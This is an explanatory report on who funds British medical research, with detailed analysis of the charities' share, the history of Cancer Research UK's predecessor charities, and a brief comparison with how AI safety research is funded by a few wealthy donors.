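# Cancer Research UK and the charities that fund British medical research, compared with the funding of AI safety

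## Who pays for medical research in Britain

The state, charities and private companies all pay for medical research in Britain, and many laboratories take money from more than one of them. The Francis Crick Institute, a large biomedical laboratory in London, receives state money from the Medical Research Council, money raised from the public by Cancer Research UK, and returns from the Wellcome Trust's very large investments. Charities pay for more cancer research than the state does.

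### The state, the universities and industry

Two government departments provide most of the state's money for medical research. The science department pays for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which contains seven research councils, each covering its own group of subjects. The health department pays for the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR).

The Medical Research Council (MRC) funds discovery research, which studies how the body functions and how disease begins, and translational research, which tries to turn such findings into tests and treatments. For much of this work, scientists propose projects, other scientists judge the proposals, and the council funds those it rates highest. The MRC also has its own laboratories. Its *About us* page lists units, centres and institutes in the UK and units in Africa, as well as its support for universities and hospitals. In its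 *Strategy of MRC*, updated in July 2026, the council puts the mechanisms of disease first and expects earlier diagnosis, better treatment and prevention to follow from them. The research councils for biology, engineering and the social sciences also fund some health research.

UKRI also gives English universities a block grant, known as quality-related funding. Universities decide how to spend it, often on permanent staff and laboratories, whereas a project grant pays for one piece of work that the funder has approved. Expert panels rate all universities' research every few years, and those ratings help to set the size of each block grant. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* sets aside £8.9bn for quality-related funding over the four years from 2026/27, against £3.3bn for projects that researchers propose to the councils out of curiosity rather than to meet a government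 priority. Both figures cover every subject, not just medicine. One part of the block grant, the Charity Research Support Fund, goes towards the overheads of research that charities fund.

The NIHR, established in 2006, funds research closer to patient care. In its profile for INAHTA, an international network of agencies that assess health technologies, it describes its field as early translational, clinical and applied research. Its Health Technology Assessment programme, which predates the institute, pays for studies of whether a treatment or test works and whether it is worth its cost to the National Health Service (NHS). A drug company may have little reason to fund such a study, particularly if it is likely to show that a cheaper treatment works just as well. A joint programme with the MRC funds some of the research between the laboratory and routine care. The NIHR also pays for the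 research networks through which NHS hospitals take part in trials. It works mainly in England; Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own health research offices.

Pharmaceutical companies spend more on health research in Britain than either the state or the charities. They mainly fund the development and testing of their own products, and they publish little about what each project costs. *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), by a partnership of the main research funders called the UK Clinical Research Collaboration, therefore has to estimate the industry total from national figures, although it counts public and charity awards one by one.

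Universities also pay for research, though they seldom plan to. Their research income does not cover the full cost of the work, so they make up the difference from other sources, including international students' fees. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Measuring what matters* (2026) rates the sustainability of research institutions as "concerning" for this reason, though it treats the quality of British health research as a national strength. The academy also stresses how much government, commercial and charitable funding depend on one another. For example, a charity's grant to a team of cancer biologists is of little use if their university cannot afford to keep the building open.

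Charities overlap most with the research councils. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration found that UKRI and the medical research charities pay for most discovery research, while government departments, chiefly the health department, pay for most research on managing disease and running health services. Many charities have a narrower scope than the MRC, which covers all of medicine. A charity typically exists for one disease or organ, and its supporters give with that disease in mind.

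### Donor-funded charities and endowed foundations

Cancer Research UK is a charity that must raise most of its money from the public each year. It was formed in 2002, when two older cancer charities merged. According to its *2025/26 in review* (2026), it supports more than 6,000 scientists, doctors and nurses and funds research on more than 200 types of cancer. It pays for work in universities and in research institutes named after it, helps turn discoveries into companies and drugs, informs patients, and campaigns on health policy. It was one of the groups that campaigned for the 2026 law that will make it illegal, from 2027, to sell tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later.

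Cancer Research UK has reserves, and it chose to draw on them in 2025/26, but it has no fund large enough to finance its work. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* puts the year's income at £696m, from gifts, wills, shops, licences on its discoveries and a few smaller sources. Investments and other income brought in £8m of that, enough to cover about a week of the £416m the charity spent on research that year. It has to raise nearly all the rest again the following year, and the total varies. Annual income ranged from £582m to £735m over the five years to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CANCER RESEARCH UK*.

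The Wellcome Trust, now known as Wellcome, is an endowed foundation, funded by the returns from its own investments, and does not raise money from the public. Sir Henry Wellcome, the founder of a pharmaceutical company, left the original fortune in his will when he died in 1936. For the next fifty years the trust owned the whole company and made its grants out of the dividends. In 1986 it began to sell shares, and it has since spread the money over stocks, property, private companies and other assets around the world. The portfolio is now worth £39.9bn, according to Wellcome's *Investments*.

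Wellcome spent £1.9bn on its charitable work in 2024/25, a little under a twentieth of its current investment portfolio. If the investments earned nothing, they could still support that rate of spending for about twenty years. The investment staff aim at least to preserve the fund's value over the long term, and they manage the flow of cash to grants so that they don't have to sell good assets at a bad time. The foundation could spread the losses from a slump in share prices over many years, whereas a donor-funded charity that lost a fifth of its gifts would have much less time to adjust.

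The two kinds of charity also answer to different people. Wellcome's board of governors does not have to raise donations, so it can fund a subject for decades whether or not the public has heard of it. Cancer Research UK also has trustees. Its supporters do not vote on grants, but they can stop giving, so the charity must keep explaining why its research deserves their money.

### The Association of Medical Research Charities

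Both organisations belong to the Association of Medical Research Charities (AMRC), which has about 150 members, all British charities that fund medical research. Some are household names. Others, such as Reverse Rett, serve people with a single rare condition, in this case Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder of brain development. The AMRC represents its members to government, advises them on how to fund research well and brings them together. Subscriptions supply over 90% of its income (AMRC, *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025*).

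Charities must meet certain requirements to belong to the AMRC. Manville (2024), the association's director of research policy, explained in a presentation to the Health Research Alliance, an American network of non-profit research funders, that the AMRC checks a charity against these requirements when it applies and audits it every five years. The central requirement is that people with the right scientific knowledge review grant applications, so that a grant does not depend on the enthusiasm of a trustee or donor. Members must also send the association details of their research spending and grants each year. For a small charity with no scientists on its staff, membership can reassure donors that somebody competent has looked at the research. In a 2024 survey, more than 90% of members said they saw membership as a badge of quality.

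The total most often quoted as "charity funding" comes from those yearly returns. AMRC members spent £1.6bn on research in the UK in 2024, according to *Medical research charities spend more than £1.6 billion in UK*, a notice from DRWF, a diabetes charity that belongs to the association. By comparison, the health department put £1.7bn into research through the NIHR in 2025/26, according to the NHS R&D Forum's *NIHR Annual Report 2025/26* (2026).

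The AMRC's £1.6bn total is a sound measure of what charities spend but a poor one of what the public gives, because it includes Wellcome's British grants as well as the money that other members raise through direct debits, wills and sponsored runs. Subtracting Wellcome's £1.9bn would not correct this, because that figure covers its spending around the world, while the AMRC total covers only research in the UK. Any estimate of what British donors pay for has to separate out Wellcome's spending in Britain first.

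The mixture of public donations and endowment income matters most to anyone who hopes to copy the British model. Only part of the billions that British charities have spent shows that large numbers of people will pay for research year after year. Wellcome's part exists because one very rich man left his company to science and later managers invested the proceeds well. A new field of research might learn from Wellcome how to make a single fortune last, but not how to win a million supporters.

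### AI safety and the question of the comparison

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers study how to make these systems behave as their designers intend, or test whether they could help someone build a weapon. Others work on laws and standards for the companies that build them.

AI safety is a far younger field than organised cancer research, and most of its philanthropic money has come from a few wealthy people. Comparing it with Cancer Research UK is therefore a useful way to examine whether it matters if a research field depends on millions of small gifts or a few large ones.

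A charity with a million supporters loses little when one of them cancels a monthly payment, but if a field's main donor loses money or interest, whole organisations may close. A dominant donor also has more influence than any ordinary giver over what researchers study, even if the donor never tries to use it. However, small gifts are expensive to collect. A charity has to pay for shops, events, advertising and staff before any money reaches scientists, and it needs a cause that strangers recognise at once. Cancer is such a cause because most people know someone who has had it. A wealthy donor who has read the arguments can, within weeks, fund work on a danger that few people have experienced.

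Wellcome complicates the contrast because it also began with one man's wealth. But Sir Henry Wellcome died in 1936, and the money now belongs to an institution with a board that plans for the long term, whereas a living donor can decide each year whether to give again. How much a field depends on its largest funder is therefore a separate question from how easily that funder can stop giving.

A single charity can also receive both small and large gifts. Legacies, the gifts people leave in their wills, are Cancer Research UK's largest single source of income, and one legacy can be worth many years of monthly donations. The charity's fundraising income fell in 2025/26 partly because the previous period included some unusually large legacies and philanthropic gifts.

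## How large the charities' share is

Times Higher Education reported that AMRC members funded almost £1.3bn of research in 2013, when the MRC spent £767m and the NIHR £959m. About half of the charities' total came from Wellcome. The charities outspent each of the state's two main medical funders, but not the two combined, which spent £1.7bn. The state also had other research councils, health offices in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and its block grants to universities. The common claim that British medical charities fund about as much research as the government therefore seems to overstate their share.

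A fair measure of the charities' share has to include every large funder and count their money in the same way. The UK Health Research Analysis comes closest to this. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration has carried it out five times, starting with data for 2004/05. In the latest round, for 2022, charities funded 36% of the research that funders could tie to particular projects, and the state funded 63%. Without Wellcome, the charities' share falls to about 20%.

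### How the partnership counted the money

The partnership approached 313 organisations with some connection to health research, and 173 took part. Of those, 152 supplied data on their awards and 21 only described their work. Few charities outside the AMRC joined, but the 124 AMRC members that took part account for about 99% of what British medical charities spend.

Each funder listed the awards it had running at any time in 2022. For about 85% of these awards, the partnership calculated the year's spending from the award's size and length. A £12,000 grant that ran for a year from October 2022 counted as £3,000, because only three of its twelve months fell in 2022. For the rest, the partnership used actual spending. Where several organisations funded one project, it tried to credit each with its own contribution to avoid double counting. It also left out £215m of awards made abroad, which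 matters for a funder as international as Wellcome.

These rules produce figures that don't match the charities' own accounts. Cancer Research UK reported £388m of research spending in 2021/22 but has £303m in the analysis, partly because the partnership lists the charity's contribution to the Francis Crick Institute elsewhere. The British Heart Foundation, the country's largest funder of heart research, reported £72m for the same year but has £88m in the analysis. With differences this large, it is unwise to compare a charity's total from one source with the government's from another.

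The partnership separated direct from indirect funding. Direct funding, £2.79bn across 18,023 awards, pays for research with stated objectives, usually after other scientists have reviewed the proposal. Indirect funding, £1.38bn, pays for resources that many projects share, such as buildings, data collections and the hospital networks that recruit patients for trials. It also covers training where the funder could not give details of the trainee's project.

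Funders differ in what they count as direct and indirect funding. The NIHR reports much of its core support separately from its research, whereas the MRC includes core costs in its programme awards. As a result, almost half of the health department's money appears as indirect funding, compared with only 7% of the MRC's. The shares people usually quote cover only direct funding, so they understate the health department's size as a funder.

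Both totals leave out industry and the money that foreign funders send to British laboratories.

### The share under different totals

UKRI supplied 40% of direct funding in 2022, or £1.13bn. Charities supplied 36%, or £997m, and the health departments of the four nations 23%, or £635m. About 1% came from other government bodies and learned societies. UKRI and the health departments together spent £1.76bn, so for every pound the state put into research projects, charities put in 57p. The claim that charities and the state contribute equally was closer to the truth in 2018, when the charities' share was 44%.

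Including indirect funding changes the balance slightly. The charities' entries in the partnership's data add up to £365m of indirect funding. Just over half came from Wellcome, including support for the Sanger Institute, its genetics research centre near Cambridge. Cancer Research UK and the Crick accounted for about £71m each. Direct and indirect funding from charities totalled £1.36bn, a third of the £4.17bn that the 152 funders recorded. UKRI supplied 36% of that £4.17bn and the health departments 31%.

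On this count, charities, the research councils and the health departments each fund roughly a third of British health research outside industry. People may still repeat the claim because they compare charities with only one of the two branches of government, which together spend about twice as much as charities do.

The £4.17bn leaves out some state money. The partnership estimated that universities put £588m of their general block grants towards health research in 2022, and that the state paid another £190m towards the overheads of research funded by health charities. It added £87m for the salaries of university doctors whom the NHS pays. These sums bring total public and charitable spending to £5.03bn. None of the extra money comes from charities, so their share falls to 27%.

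The partnership used national statistics to estimate total spending, including industry's, at £10.13bn. Charities supplied about 13% of this, and companies spent £5.01bn. The company figure is the least certain because the Office for National Statistics had changed its methods and no longer published a separate figure for pharmaceuticals, so the partnership adjusted the 2020 figure for inflation. The remaining £5.12bn, for public and charitable research, is close to the £5.03bn the partnership reached by adding up awards, which gives some confidence in both estimates.

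| What the total includes | Total in 2022 | All charities | Charities without Wellcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | £2.79bn | 36% | 20% |
| Direct and indirect funding | £4.17bn | 33% | 17% |
| All public and charitable spending | £5.03bn | 27% | 14% |
| Public, charitable and industry spending | £10.13bn | 13% | 7% |

Direct funding is the best guide to who chooses the projects, while the £5.03bn total better shows who bears the whole cost. Fundraisers have their own reasons for choosing a total. UKRI's *Health research* notes that charities like to open an appeal with the small percentage of national research spending that goes to their disease, and that percentage depends heavily on what the total includes.

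The partnership counted £107.5m for the Crick as charity funding. The Crick is legally a charity, but more than half of this money came from taxpayers through the MRC. In 2021/22 the MRC gave £58.8m of the Crick's £107.4m core funding, Cancer Research UK gave £38.0m and Wellcome gave £10.6m. Counting the MRC's contribution as state funding lowers the charities' share of direct and indirect funding from 33% to 31%, which weakens the claim only slightly.

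### Wellcome and the money that donors give

Wellcome made £451m of direct awards in Britain in 2022, or £640m including indirect funding, which was nearly half of all charity funding. Other charities supplied £546m of direct funding, about 20% of the national total, and the state supplied more than three times that amount.

Even this fifth is slightly more than the share the public gives. It includes the rest of the Crick's entry, although only about a third of the institute's core funding came from Cancer Research UK's supporters. Counting only that third lowers the share to 19%. The fifth also includes smaller endowed foundations, such as the Health Foundation, which had £3.7m of direct awards, and LifeArc, a self-funded organisation that helps turn discoveries into medicines, which had £3.0m. Those sums are too small to change the share much.

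Charities as a whole fund less medical research than the government does, and charities that depend on donors fund far less. Donors still supply roughly half a billion pounds a year of project funding.

Cancer Research UK had £232m of direct awards in 2022 and the British Heart Foundation £85m, which together make up 58% of the charity money outside Wellcome. The other 121 AMRC members in the analysis shared about £185m, an average of £1.5m each. Only a few had much more than that, including Barts Charity, which supports hospitals and research in east London (£18.5m), Versus Arthritis (£18.1m) and Breast Cancer Now (£14.9m). Many had less than £100,000, including Alopecia UK and the Lullaby Trust, which works to prevent sudden infant death.

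Millions of people may give to medical research, but a scientist looking for a large grant from donated money has few charities to apply to. Smaller charities can still make a difference to a neglected disease, where a single fellowship may keep a researcher in the field, but they could not replace a large funder if it withdrew.

### Cancer, heart disease and discovery research

Charities paid for 68% of direct cancer research in the UK in 2022, £321m out of £469m. UKRI paid for £98m and the health departments for £48m. Cancer Research UK alone paid for £223m, almost half of the national total and well above the £146m from UKRI and the health departments combined. More than 30 smaller charities also fund mainly cancer research.

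Heart research has a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Charities supplied 64% of direct funding for cardiovascular research, just over £104m of £164m. The British Heart Foundation provided about four-fifths of the charities' total, and its £85m was more than the £59m from UKRI and the health departments. In both fields, one donor-funded charity spends more on research projects than the state does, even without counting Wellcome's funding.

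The way funders label their awards affects these percentages. An award could carry up to five disease categories, and the partnership divided the award's value equally among them. The British Heart Foundation labelled all its awards as cardiovascular only, even though some of its research concerns how other conditions affect the heart. Another funder might have split such a study between two diseases. The cardiovascular category also leaves out stroke, for which charities supplied only 18% of direct funding. Adding stroke to heart disease lowers the charities' share from 64% to 57%.

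A more serious objection is that no one can assign indirect funding to a disease, and the state provides most of it. For example, the health department's £566m of indirect funding helps to pay for centres that run early trials of cancer drugs, yet none of it appears in the cancer total. A rough calculation could include some of this money by using cancer's 17% share of direct funding. If cancer also benefited from 17% of the state's £1.01bn of indirect funding, the state's contribution to cancer research would rise from £146m to nearly £320m. Adding just Cancer Research UK's indirect spending to the charities' total would bring it to about £390m. Charities would still spend more than the state, but by a much smaller margin, and Cancer Research UK alone would no longer outspend the state.

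Cancer scientists also draw on research that isn't specific to any one disease, such as work on how cells copy their DNA. A quarter of all direct funding, £691m, went to such research, and UKRI supplied 53% of that amount. Charities fund most projects specifically on cancer, while the state funds more of the general biology they rely on.

Charities' high share of national funding depends on cancer and heart disease, two causes to which the public gives generously. Outside those fields, charities, including Wellcome, supplied about 26% of direct funding. They paid for 43% of research on inflammation and the immune system and 36% of research on the brain and nerves, but 21% of mental health research and only 9% of research on diseases of the lungs and airways, where they spent £6m.

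Across all diseases, charities come closest to matching the state in discovery research, which the partnership's classification divides into normal biology and the causes of disease. Charities spent £581m on the two groups in 2022, compared with £594m from UKRI and £50m from the health departments. Wellcome must account for a good part of the charities' spending, since funding curiosity-driven science is one of its main purposes. Charities' share is much smaller in testing treatments in patients, where they spent £57m, compared with £194m from the health departments and £72m from UKRI. Clinical trials are so expensive that a small charity could spend its whole budget on one.

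### What has changed since 2022

The AMRC's total rose by nearly a third in a year, from £1.6bn in 2024 to £2.1bn in 2025, according to its *Medical research charities* (2026). It had grown little in the previous few years, as DRWF's *Difficult decisions made by charities funding medical research following pandemic* put the 2021 total at £1.55bn. The 2025 total is also higher in cash terms than the £1.9bn the AMRC gave for 2019, but prices rose by far more than a tenth over that period, so the research that £1.9bn paid for in 2019 would have cost more than £2.1bn in 2025.

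The AMRC's one-page summary does not explain the jump, but its other figures narrow the possibilities. Charities in general probably did not just do more of everything, because that should have sharply raised the numbers of researchers, trials and hospital posts. The number of researchers' salaries paid by members rose only about 8%, from more than 25,000 in 2024 to more than 27,000 in 2025. Clinical trials and studies fell from over 1,200, the figure DRWF reported for 2024, to 1,127, and research posts in the NHS fell from 1,216 to 1,110. A surge of new members is also unlikely, because the 2025 total covers 147 charities, about the usual number.

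Spending by one or a few large members would fit these figures better, and Wellcome is the obvious candidate. Its worldwide charitable spending rose in the year to September 2025, by about £300m according to a summary of the Wellcome Trust's *Annual Financial Report*, or £400m according to Devex's *Wellcome's top grantees in fiscal year 2024-2025*. If all of the extra money had gone to British research, it would explain most of the AMRC's £500m rise, but some probably went abroad, so Wellcome is only a likely part of the explanation. Cancer Research UK cannot have contributed much, because its research spending of £416m in 2025/26 was only £28m more than in 2021/22.

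The £2.1bn can't be taken as evidence of a surge in public giving until the cause of the increase is clear. Wellcome supplied about half of AMRC members' research money in 2013 and again in 2022. If it also did so in 2024, the other members spent about £0.8bn that year. The same calculation would be unreliable for 2025, because Wellcome's own growth may have caused the change in the total.

State funding has also grown. The health department put £1.7bn into research through the NIHR in 2025/26, compared with £1.14bn in the 2022 analysis, though the methods of counting differ. Charities' £2.1bn is more than the NIHR's budget but less than the NIHR's and MRC's combined, if the MRC still spends about the £767m it had in the 2022 analysis (coincidentally the same figure as in 2013). A full comparison would also need the other research councils, the devolved health offices and the block grants.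 With those included, the state's contribution was already about £3.6bn in 2022.

A new analysis would show how far the shares have moved, but it may not appear for some time. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration raised the idea of a sixth round in 2026 but did not commit to it, and warned that the series could continue only if funders found better ways to share their data. Collecting spreadsheets from 152 organisations is slow, and the results for 2022 came out on 1 February 2024, according to Research Professional News' *Report reveals funding was £110 million lower in real terms*. At the same pace, a count of awards active in 2026 would not appear until early 2028. Until then, anyone can rework the 2022 figures, because the partnership made the underlying data public, as reported in UKRI's *Largest study of UK health research funding released today*.

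## How cancer charities moved from rich patrons to mass giving

Donors were already paying for most British cancer research by the late 1960s. In November 1969 the minister Gerry Fowler told the Commons that about £5m a year was spent on research directly concerned with cancer, including about £2m of public money (Hansard, 1969). Two charities raised most of the rest: the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, founded in 1902, and the British Empire Cancer Campaign, founded in 1923. Both had at first sought money from rich donors, and they merged in 2002 to form Cancer Research UK.

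### The Fund and its patrons

In September 1901 Thomas Rudd, a wealthy businessman, wrote anonymously to a London newspaper, the *St James's Gazette*, to suggest a public subscription for the study of cancer. Henry Morris, a surgeon at the Middlesex Hospital, replied in print that any such money should go to his hospital's own cancer laboratories. Rudd called at Morris's house the next day and persuaded him otherwise. According to Peel (2015) in *Science Snaps*, Morris then brought in the Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons, and an appeal for £100,000 opened in *The Times* in April 1902.

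The plan relied on Rudd's contacts in the City of London, but he fell ill and died before he could approach them. With only about £20,000 raised, the organisers decided against studying patients, which would have cost more, and settled for tumour samples and laboratory animals. They opened two rooms on the Victoria Embankment in July 1902 with £33,460 in the bank, a third of their target. Peel considers the shortfall lucky because it pushed the Fund into the laboratory science it became known for. The shortfall, due partly to Rudd's death, was also an early case of funding determining what cancer researchers studied.

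Donors who gave the Fund £1,000 or more chose three of its five trustees, according to *Cancer Research* (1902), an editorial in the medical weekly *The Hospital*. For comparison, the Fund offered its first head of research £800 a year. The trustees mainly received reports, while an executive committee of twelve doctors and scientists directed the work. Large donors therefore had some oversight of the Fund but no say over its experiments.

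The biggest gifts came over the next few years. In September 1903 W. Waldorf Astor, heir to an American property fortune, gave £20,000, and the Fund still wanted £25,000, according to a cable in the Thames Star's *Cancer Research Fund* (1903). If the target was still £100,000, the Fund now had about £75,000, more than a quarter of it from Astor. Three years later the Bischoffsheims, a banking family, gave £40,000, more than the Fund had owned when it opened (Waikato Times, *Cancer Research*, 1906). *Princely Gift to Charities*, a newspaper report of the time, describes how the couple divided £100,000 among charities to mark their golden wedding, and the £40,000 seems to have been part of that sum.

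Cables like these recorded the largest gifts, not the yearly accounts, so they don't show the patrons' exact share of the budget. Still, two families had given £60,000 to a charity that had first appealed to the whole country for £100,000. In its first decade, the Fund was financed more like AI safety, which has a few wealthy backers, than like the charity it later became.

Even with such patrons, the Fund was short of money. In July 1909 another editorial in *The Hospital*, *The Cancer Research Fund* (1909), urged the public not to let "straitened circumstances" hold the work back. A few weeks later the trustees of Henry Barnato, who had made a fortune in mining, gave £250,000 to the Middlesex Hospital for a cancer institute with beds for patients as well as laboratories, according to a newspaper report also headed *Cancer Research*. Donors could help cancer patients immediately by giving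 to a hospital, whereas the Fund could offer only research.

### The Campaign and the Medical Research Council

Doctors and scientists founded the British Empire Cancer Campaign to do what the Fund had given up. Cancer Research UK's *Our tenth birthday but more than a century of history* (2012) attributes the split to their belief that cancer research should pay more attention to patients and less to basic biology.

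The organisers appealed to a much wider public, though they too relied on well-connected people. Leading physicians, surgeons, scientists and bankers signed the first appeal, which went out across Britain and the Dominions. The Red Cross lent its organisation and one donor paid the preliminary expenses, the Timaru Herald's *Fighting Cancer* (1923) reported. The Spectator (1923) reported that cancer had caused one in seven deaths among people over thirty in 1921, so few families could assume it would not affect them. When the Duke of York presided over the formal launch at the Mansion House in 1924, the organisers had £84,000 of the £1m they wanted, according to the newspaper report *A Vital Fight*.

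The established bodies did not welcome them. The Fund feared for its donations and the MRC for its authority over the direction of medical research, according to *Cancer Research Campaign formerly British Empire Cancer Campaign*, the Campaign's archive history in AIM25, a catalogue of London archives. *Clinical Trials and the Reorganization of Medical Research* (Valier and Timmermann, 2008) summarises Joan Austoker's argument, made in her 1988 history of the Fund, that Walter Fletcher, the MRC's secretary, was determined to bring all British medical research under the council. He objected when the clinician-led Campaign refused to co-operate with the council in administering cancer funds. He also objected to the Ministry of Health's plans for its own cancer research, and that dispute contributed to a formal agreement between the ministry and the council in 1924 on who was responsible for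 what.

Fletcher could appeal to the respectable principle that scientists should be free to follow the most promising work, whatever the Ministry of Health's current policies. The government had kept the MRC separate from the ministry for this reason. The principle was harder to use against the Campaign, whose own scientists and doctors disagreed with him about which research was promising. Pickstone (2007), in *Contested Cumulations*, observes that the MRC was less friendly to clinical research in the 1920s than it became after the Second World War, so a Campaign under Fletcher's direction might well have lost its reason to exist.

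The council had no legal control over money donated to the Campaign, and the Campaign remained independent. It became a large funder of laboratory science and clinical work at universities, hospitals and institutes. Booth, in a review of *A history of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund 1902-1986*, mentions that the Fund also had early conflicts with the MRC and the health department.

Relations had improved by 1969, when the MRC had representatives on both charities' scientific advisory committees. Fowler even made the case to Parliament for the charities' independence. He said that experts disagreed about which research would succeed, and that charities could fund unlikely ideas on which the state could spend only sparingly.

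### How the donors multiplied

The Campaign's lasting contribution to fundraising was probably its regional organisation. A Yorkshire council formed in Leeds in May 1925, and another for Lancashire, Cheshire and North Wales had followed by 1928, according to the newspaper report *Fight to Check Cancer*. The councils did not begin as mass movements. Yorkshire Cancer Research's *History* describes how the Yorkshire council opened its first appeal in January 1926 with a hotel luncheon, at which the distinguished guests pledged £50,000. The council had found its own rich patrons in Yorkshire instead of London, but it also gave the Campaign local people who could go on to ask the wider public for money.

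Large gifts also remained important to the Fund. Time's *Medicine* column reported in the 1920s that Lord Atholstan, a Canadian newspaper owner, had given it a further $100,000.

Forty years later the charities' income was very different. The Office of Health Economics, a research body set up by the drug industry, broke down the income of eight medical research charities in 1961 and 1962 in *The Finance of Medical Research* (1964). Just over half came from the public's regular subscriptions and donations, a quarter from legacies and about a tenth from investments. Special fundraising, such as selling Christmas cards, also brought in about a tenth and was growing faster than any other source. The figures are mostly about cancer, since the Campaign spent £1.2m of the £1.8m that the eight charities spent on research in 1962.

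Some gifts may have been large, since a "donation" could be a cheque for £10,000 and a legacy could be a whole estate. But income that came mainly from subscriptions and wills no longer depended on one or two families. The change must have happened between the luncheon in Leeds and 1961, and was probably gradual. A new field that hopes to copy it will probably have to wait, since by 1961 the Fund was nearly sixty years old and the Campaign nearly forty.

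Some people left legacies simply to "cancer research", and lawyers then had to work out which charity they had meant. In 1963 the Campaign added the words "for Research" to its name, partly to strengthen its claim to such gifts. The public also tended to confuse the "British Empire" charity with the "Imperial" one, and in 1970 the Campaign became the Cancer Research Campaign, according to AIM25's catalogue.

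By 1968 the two charities had almost the same income. John Fraser, the Labour MP who opened the debate in 1969, put the Campaign's at £2.47m and the Fund's at £2.53m. He gave the MRC's current spending on cancer as £1.57m. Fowler spoke of the "enormous effort" that people in his constituency made for the Campaign every year.

Fraser was less happy with how the charities used the money. The Campaign had distributed £1.77m among about 80 research bodies. The Fund, which ran its own laboratories in Lincoln's Inn Fields, had spent only about a third of its income on research and put £1.56m aside. Meanwhile the Institute of Cancer Research, another London organisation, had a yearly deficit of £200,000 and was giving staff notice. Fraser said this must seem incredible to the ordinary man in the street.

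The Fund had a reasonable defence, most of which Fraser himself supplied. It employed 400 people and, as far as he knew, received nothing from the MRC, so it had to save for new buildings and for years when the public gave less. Fraser suggested that the government might guarantee the Fund's running costs so that it could spend more freely, but Fowler replied that the MRC could support only particular projects. Mass giving had made the Fund independent of its early patrons but had not given it a secure income.

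Fraser also told the House that about 99% of what the charities collected went into research. This is hard to believe, because the Office of Health Economics had found from the charities' accounts that earlier in the decade administration and appeals took just over a tenth of their income.

Charity shops and mass sporting events came later. The Fund held the first Race for Life in 1994, in Battersea Park in London, where several hundred women ran to raise money. Sponsored events like this relied on the runners to ask for donations. A runner collects from friends and colleagues, many of whom would have thrown away a letter from the Fund, and may bring some of them along to run the next year.

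### The merger of 2002

The two charities merged to form Cancer Research UK on 4 February 2002. The Fund had an annual income of £124m and the Campaign £101m, for a total of about £225m, compared with the £5m they raised in 1968. Prices had risen roughly elevenfold in between, so their combined income had grown about fourfold in real terms.

The new charity argued publicly that the merger would let it do bigger things. At its launch Cancer Research UK (2002) announced five projects: a £40m institute in Cambridge for 300 researchers, a £15m institute in Oxford to study cancer and other diseases across whole populations, a new institute in Newcastle, a larger one in Glasgow, and a collaboration with America's National Cancer Institute. The launch statement cited unnamed experts who believed the projects would make Britain "the world's new hope" for finding cures. Hagan repeated the phrase with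 some irony in *Will Cancer Research UK make a difference?*

The better argument for the merger is that the original reason for having two charities had largely gone. The Fund had started as a laboratory and the Campaign as a funder of work on patients. By the 1980s, as Booth's review notes, the Fund also had research units in universities and medical schools, and with its support St Bartholomew's Hospital had helped to establish cancer drug treatment as a speciality in Britain. The Campaign had long paid for laboratory science. The two charities were asking the same people for money to do much the same things, under names that the public had confused for decades. The list of projects is not strong evidence that they needed to merge, because universities and other charities were to share in the projects, and the Fund could probably have managed the Cambridge institute by itself over several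 years.

Complaints about poor co-ordination were just as old. Fraser had pointed out that both charities refused to join the British Cancer Council, set up in 1968 to co-ordinate the field. In 2001, shortly before the merger, the main government and charitable funders formed the National Cancer Research Institute to plan together.

Fowler had made the opposing argument in 1969, long before anyone proposed this merger. He thought that a monolithic organisation had few advantages in itself, and that independent funders checked one another's judgement. Before 2002, a scientist whom the Fund turned down could apply to the Campaign. Afterwards, a single charity controlled most of the donated money for cancer research, so its committees' mistakes mattered more.

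Some critics objected to both charities whether or not they merged. Ochert, in *The cancer in our charities*, reported that Samuel Epstein, an American professor of environmental medicine, had accused them of conflicts of interest and demanded drastic reforms. The charities denied the charges. Ochert also noted that the Fund carried out a third of all British cancer research, so a merger could concentrate a large share of that research in one charity.

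### Why British cancer research relies on charity

People often explain Britain's reliance on charity by how early the charities began, and this is partly right. According to *Half a Century of Medical Research* (Thomson, 1973), the idea that the state should promote medical research came later to Britain than to France or Germany. The committee that became the MRC began work in 1913, eleven years after the Fund, and had only about £55,000 a year for all of medicine. By the time the state had much money to spend on cancer, the charities already had laboratories, committees and lists of subscribers.

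But charity came first in America too. The American Society for the Control of Cancer, which later became the American Cancer Society, was founded in 1913 and in the 1920s was known mainly for educating the public. The federal government's National Cancer Institute, whose early years Shimkin recounts in *As Memory Serves*, was not founded until 1937, but the state still overtook the charity.

The NHS is another possible explanation. Thomson notes that until the twentieth century, private fees and charity paid for most curative medicine, and the charity went through voluntary hospitals. Those hospitals were still competing with cancer research for gifts in 1909, as the Barnato money shows. State insurance and council hospitals later took on part of the cost of treatment, and in 1948 the NHS took over most of the voluntary hospitals. Donors who cared about medicine could then turn to research.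 The timing fits well, since the Office of Health Economics found that half the medical research charities of the early 1960s had been founded, or had turned to research, during the 1950s.

The American figures in the same pamphlet make it doubtful that the NHS was essential. The United States spent about £370m on medical research in 1961, of which the federal government supplied £205m and drug companies £81m. The remaining £84m, or 23%, came from charities, trusts and any other sources. British charities and trusts spent about £2.3m on research that year, a tenth of the national total excluding new buildings. Americans therefore relied more on private giving for research than the British did, even though they had no national health service.

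The growth of government spending set the United States apart. Federal support for medical research nearly tripled between 1959 and 1963, from £125.5m to £347m, and no charity funded by donations was likely to keep up. The National Cancer Institute's budget has recently been around $7bn a year, many times the American Cancer Society's entire income. By 1961 the British government was spending a fourteenth as much as the American one, and its budget was growing more slowly.

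The Office of Health Economics suspected that the NHS was part of the reason. It argued that a government that runs hospitals has to meet this year's needs first, while the American government, which mostly did not pay for treatment, could meet its responsibility for the nation's health by funding research. If that is right, the NHS encouraged reliance on charity both by freeing donors from supporting hospitals and by holding back state spending on research. The second effect looks more important, because American donors gave generously even though they had not been freed from supporting hospitals.

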